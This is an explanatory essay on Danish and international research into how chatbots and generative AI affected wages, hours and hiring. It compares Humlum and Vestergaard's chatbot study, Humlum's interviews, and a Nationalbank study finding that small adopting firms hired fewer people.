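Difference-in-differences misses any effect that adopters and non-adopters share. Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think such spillovers were small. Non-adopters at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use fared like non-adopters elsewhere. The 11 occupations studied accounted for a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. When asked, 99.5% of non-adopters said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

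They also built a model in which one firm's chatbots affect workers elsewhere only by changing that firm's own output, pay or employment. Since pay and employment hadn't changed at firms that adopted chatbots, the model implies almost no effect on workers elsewhere. The model accounts for competition between employers but not for other ways chatbots could affect workers. Teachers got extra work because their students used AI, regardless of what happened to the pay of teachers who used it themselves. Similarly, a law firm might lose business because its clients began drafting their own contracts. The steady 20% share is evidence against large losses of this kind, but it could have stayed the same even if work shifted from younger to older workers.

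Hiring freezes in anticipation of AI are harder to rule out. Humlum and Vestergaard list them, along with the wider economy, among the possible causes of the decline in early-career jobs. They tested whether adopting chatbots reduced junior hiring, so their results can't show whether employers cut it in anticipation of AI.

The survey also reached only people who still worked in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it missed, for example, a copywriter who lost her job to ChatGPT in 2023 and never found another. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used the registers to find everyone who had been at the surveyed workplaces throughout January 2021 to November 2022, and followed them even if they later left. These workers' hours changed by the same amount whether or not their employer went on to encourage chatbots, and those whose employer did were no more likely to leave their occupation. This check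 works well for layoffs at surviving workplaces, but it can't cover a workplace that closed or dismissed its whole marketing team before June 2024, because nobody was left to survey.

Workers may also exaggerate how much chatbots help them, as some experiments have found. The main results don't depend on those claims, since pay and hours come from the registers. Workers' answers about pay match the records, with 97.7% of adopters saying chatbots had made no difference to it. If workers do overstate their time savings, the lack of any effect on pay is easier to explain. The evidence on new tasks is more vulnerable to exaggeration because it comes entirely from the survey.

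### From small effects to reorganized work

The study changed considerably between May 2025 and March 2026, though both versions use the same two surveys:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* | *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* |
| Pay and hours data end | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Average effects on pay ruled out | Above 1% | Above 2% |
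| Comparison group for adopters | All non-adopters | Non-adopters without employer encouragement |
| Main way of comparing workplaces | Share of workers using chatbots | Employer encouragement |

The bound probably widened because the newer version uses a smaller comparison group and estimates each year separately, which leaves less data for each estimate. The estimates still center on zero, so the wider bound doesn't mean that an effect had started to appear. Humlum and Vestergaard kept the same National Bureau of Economic Research working paper number, so articles that cite 1% and articles that cite 2% describe the same study.

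Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, the interpretation changed more than the results. In 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard wrote that their findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformation". They attributed the null result to modest time savings, and workers reported receiving only 3% to 7% of those savings as higher pay. In 2026, they argued that a transformation was under way inside workplaces, where new tasks absorbed the time saved before it could affect pay or hours. The 2026 version also added the test on early-career workers and gave much more prominence to changes of occupation.

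Some evidence supports the newer account. Workers who reported larger time savings were more likely to report new tasks, and 85% of users who saved time spent some of it on different tasks. But a 3% time saving might have left pay unchanged even without any reorganization. Humlum and Vestergaard present the link between reorganized work and steady pay as a conjecture. They had no company accounts for the years after 2022, so they could not check whether the reorganized workplaces were producing more.

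## Humlum's public statements on AI and jobs, tested against later evidence

Humlum's main public comments on AI and jobs come from two interviews in mid-2025 and from a summary of the chatbot study that he and Vestergaard published in 2026. He mostly discussed why chatbots hadn't changed pay and how long that would last.

### Interviews in 2025

Fortune published the earlier interview on 18 May 2025 as *Study looking at AI chatbots in 7,000 workplaces finds ‘no significant impact’* (Ivanova, 2025). In it, Humlum took the view that experiments finding large productivity gains from chatbots were incomplete rather than wrong. Researchers had mostly studied the work that AI speeds up most, such as writing code and marketing copy. Humlum also asked what people do with the time they save, since drafting an email faster helps little if the next task isn't productive. Many workers also used chatbots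 without knowing whether their boss approved, which made it awkward to say that AI had made them faster and ask for more work.

A month later Humlum discussed the result on a podcast from his own business school, Chicago Booth Review's *Why AI Isn’t Boosting the Economy* (2025). He said it had surprised him because the experiments showed remarkable gains within a short time that did not appear in the registers. Chatbot users' pay wasn't drifting upward relative to other people's, so he thought the small effects might "stick for a while".

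Humlum compared language models with the steam engine and electricity, which took several decades to reach their full potential. In the Fortune interview, he had said that manufacturers took a couple of decades to replace the central steam engine with an assembly line that ran on electric power. He expected chatbots to follow a similar course. Workers had started using them on their own initiative, and he thought larger gains would come once employers reorganized work so that people could do more work or more valuable work.

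This theory weakens the flat pay trend as evidence for his view. If the gains come only after reorganization, pay would look flat in the first two years whether or not a large change was coming. The comparison with electricity gives a reason to expect a delay but doesn't show how long it will be, and Humlum later described the adoption of chatbots as the fastest of any technology in recent history.

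The podcast's host, Hal Weitzman, asked whether companies would simply use AI to get rid of people. Humlum called that a valid concern, but said he had found no sign of layoffs or hiring freezes at the workplaces that adopted chatbots fastest. Their total employment and wage bills had developed like those of other workplaces. When Weitzman suggested that nobody needed to fear chatbots, Humlum replied that, on a positive reading, "there's still time to act". He didn't say what action to take, but earlier in the conversation he had said that employers and policymakers could narrow the gender gap in chatbot use, and that training seemed especially effective.

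Chicago Booth Review presented the episode as being about AI's effects on company earnings and economic growth, which the study did not measure. Humlum also went a little beyond what the study measured when he said that chatbots had made no difference to productivity. His only direct evidence on productivity was workers' own estimates of the time they saved, which showed a small gain.

### The warning about headline figures

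By 2026 Humlum's emphasis had moved to changes that aren't visible in pay data. In the summary of the revised study, he said that anyone who looks only at headline employment and wage numbers "will miss the transformation already underway". Humlum and Vestergaard compared the situation with economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

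They advise governments to have statistical agencies track new tasks and changes of occupation alongside pay and employment, and they warn policymakers against attributing broad trends to AI without separate evidence on who adopted it. They also state that firms adopting generative AI are not driving the fall in early-career jobs in exposed occupations. Their data don't support so firm a claim, because the margin of error is wide enough to include a sizable effect.

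Humlum's RFBerlin profile mentions an interest in how reskilling policies may help workers adapt, and he argued against a robot tax in his robot paper. In the two interviews and the 2026 summary, he endorses no particular AI law and does not discuss wider risks from advanced AI.

Some economists in the AI industry read the American data similarly. In July 2026, Lichtenberg quoted Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, as seeing no significant impact of AI on the US labor market (*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026).

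### The Nationalbank study

Evidence from the same country's registers soon directly challenged Humlum's statement about hiring. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, found that firms that first used AI in 2023 later employed markedly fewer people than their earlier growth implied. Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, released the working paper on 16 September 2026.

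Bonin and colleagues identified adopters from Statistics Denmark's survey of firms' IT use. The EU's statistical office dropped its AI questions in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them, so Danish data show which firms were new to AI in 2023. The economists wanted early adopters because employment adjusts slowly. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, almost entirely because of tools that generate text and code. They argue that by 2025 AI was so common that firms without it no longer made a credible comparison group.

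They then linked the survey to matched employer-employee data covering every wage payment by month. Adopters were larger than non-adopters from the outset and employed more people in exposed occupations, so the researchers estimated each firm's path in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far it later departed from that path. For example, a hypothetical firm that grew from 46 employees to 50 over those two years would be on a path to 56 three years later. If it still had 50, it would be 11% below its path without having cut any jobs.

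The last step compares adopters' departures with those of non-adopters in the same industry. In an earlier version, which they presented at a Bank of England conference in June, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *Prompting Change*, wrote this as

$$\tilde{Y}_{ft} = \delta_{\text{ind}(f)} + \delta_{\text{size}(f)} + \mu_t + \sum_{\tau \neq \text{Jan 2023}} \beta_\tau A_f \mathbf{1}\{t=\tau\} + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

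Here $\tilde{Y}_{ft}$ is the logarithm of firm $f$'s employment in month $t$, minus the firm's trend and seasonal pattern. The two $\delta$ terms account for differences between industries and size groups, and $\mu_t$ accounts for changes common to all firms. The indicator $A_f$ equals one for firms that first used AI in 2023, and each $\beta_\tau$ is these adopters' extra departure from trend in month $\tau$.

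In the September paper, employment at adopters was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025, relative to non-adopters. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which ended up roughly 15% below trend. Larger adopters kept their total employment on trend but shifted it from exposed occupations to others.

Adopting firms hired less rather than dismissing more people. The number of employees who had been at the firm for less than two years fell about 24% below trend, and the workforce got older. Employment in exposed occupations fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and the decline was sharper among young, university-educated workers. Wages did not respond.

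Hardly any of this shows up in Denmark's total employment, because the firms that adopted AI and shrank employ too few people. Industries more exposed to AI did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to adoption. The rest came about because those industries had more firms that were shrinking anyway.

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, since a firm's decisions about AI and staff probably follow from one strategy. A small advertising agency that expects lean years might buy chatbot subscriptions and stop recruiting for the same reason. About half of the adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable for them. The researchers take this as a sign that firms answered the survey honestly, but it also makes it less obvious that AI was already doing the work of the people those firms didn't hire.

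The gap Bonin and colleagues found could also be a statistical artifact. Adopters and non-adopters both followed their trends almost exactly before 2023, but this is partly automatic because the researchers fitted each firm's trend to those same years. If some small firms grew unusually fast in 2021 and 2022 and then returned to normal, they would fall further behind the extended trend every month, and the gap would widen along a roughly straight line, as it did in the study. Comparing firms within an industry removes any slowdown that adopters and non-adopters shared, but not one that was worse among adopters.

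### Why the two Danish studies disagree

The two studies agree on wages. They conflict on employment, since Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect at the workplaces that took up chatbots.

| | Chatbot study (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Nationalbank study (Bonin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of adoption | Workers' reports of chatbot use and employer encouragement | Firms' own reports that they first used AI in 2023 |
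| Firms covered | 7,000 workplaces with staff in 11 exposed occupations | About 4,000 surveyed firms (June version), all occupations |
| End date | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Comparison | Changes at workplaces with and without employer encouragement | Departure from each firm's own earlier path, relative to non-adopters |
| Result | No effect on pay or hours; effects above 2% ruled out | Employment 6% below path after two years, 11% by late 2025; wages flat |

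Neither team seems to have responded to the other. In June, Bonin and colleagues listed the chatbot study as related research but did not discuss the conflict, and the current version of that study is older than both Nationalbank papers. The explanations below are therefore inferences.

The extra year of data explains only part of the difference. The Nationalbank gap had already reached about 6% around the time the chatbot data end, and an effect of that size on employment should have been visible at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The difference is even harder to explain because Humlum and Vestergaard sampled exposed occupations, where the Nationalbank economists found the largest declines.

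Firm size may matter more. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers, so large employers probably count for more in their averages, and large adopters in the Nationalbank data kept their headcount on trend. But in the June version, the researchers estimated a decline of about 8% over two years and saw the same general pattern when they gave more weight to firms with more employees, which complicates this explanation.

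The two definitions of an adopter also differ in timing. A workplace that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 might have started two years or two months earlier. If only a third of the encouraging workplaces had been using AI since 2023, and only those had cut hiring, a 6% shortfall among them would average out to 2% across the group, about the smallest effect that Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out. Their comparison workplaces also had some AI use, which would further hide a real decline.

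Late adoption and the fitted trends look like the most plausible explanations. Late adoption would mean that the chatbot study missed a fall in hiring that had already begun, while the fitted trends would mean that the Nationalbank estimate is too large. Researchers could find out which is right by following the workplaces in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey through 2025 and separating small employers and early starters from the rest.

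Humlum and Vestergaard's check on people who already had jobs before ChatGPT came out cannot measure the effect on people who lose out when a firm stops recruiting, because those people never appear on the firm's payroll.

### Evidence from other countries

Five days after the Nationalbank paper, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) published *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, a study of 41 countries that used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records. Their results differed from both earlier sets of findings. Chandar is also one of the economists who reported the American finding on early-career workers in exposed occupations.

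They counted a company as an adopter if its job advertisements involved the use of generative AI, then compared adopters' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. This helps because a decision at headquarters in one country is less likely to reflect business conditions at a branch in another. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because a parent company that is expanding everywhere may also be more likely to adopt AI.

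Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that the junior share of the workforce fell at affiliates of AI-adopting companies, mainly because senior employment grew. For example, if an affiliate with 30 juniors and 70 seniors adds 10 seniors, its junior share falls from 30% to about 27% without any junior losing a job. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that total employment rose modestly. Senior employment moved toward AI-exposed occupations, while junior employment may have moved away from them.

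This study conflicts with both Danish ones, on different points. Humlum and Vestergaard found no relative fall in the share of 22-to-25-year-olds at workplaces that encouraged AI use, although age and seniority aren't the same thing. Bonin and colleagues found lower total employment at adopters. The second conflict may be smaller than it looks, because companies with foreign affiliates tend to be large, and large Danish adopters didn't shrink either. Together, the two results suggest that small firms use AI to avoid recruiting while large ones change whom they recruit, but nobody has tested that directly.

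European data provide some support for Humlum's doubts about job losses. In *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. To separate the effect of AI from existing differences between firms that adopt it and firms that don't, they predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rates of similar American firms. They estimate that AI raised labor productivity by 4% and found no harm to employment. The productivity gain is larger than Humlum's account of a long wait for such gains would suggest, though it may not have come from chatbots.

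### Whether the 2024 result still holds

Later Danish evidence on pay supports Humlum's expectation that small effects would last. The Nationalbank economists found wages flat at adopting firms through late 2025. But in June they cautioned that their comparison between firms can't detect a change in what a whole occupation earns. The chatbot study has the same missing intercept problem.

Humlum's statement that fast adopters had not frozen hiring is now in doubt, at least for small firms. His warning that headline figures can hide changes has held up better, although he was referring to new tasks and reorganized work, and the Nationalbank economists instead found jobs that small firms never filled.

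The chatbot study cannot show how current AI affects work, because its data end before the wide use of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Brookings, the Washington think tank, argued in a 2026 review that even a solid result about one generation of language models could quickly become obsolete as the technology improves. That also applies to the Nationalbank estimates, which describe firms that began with the tools of 2023.
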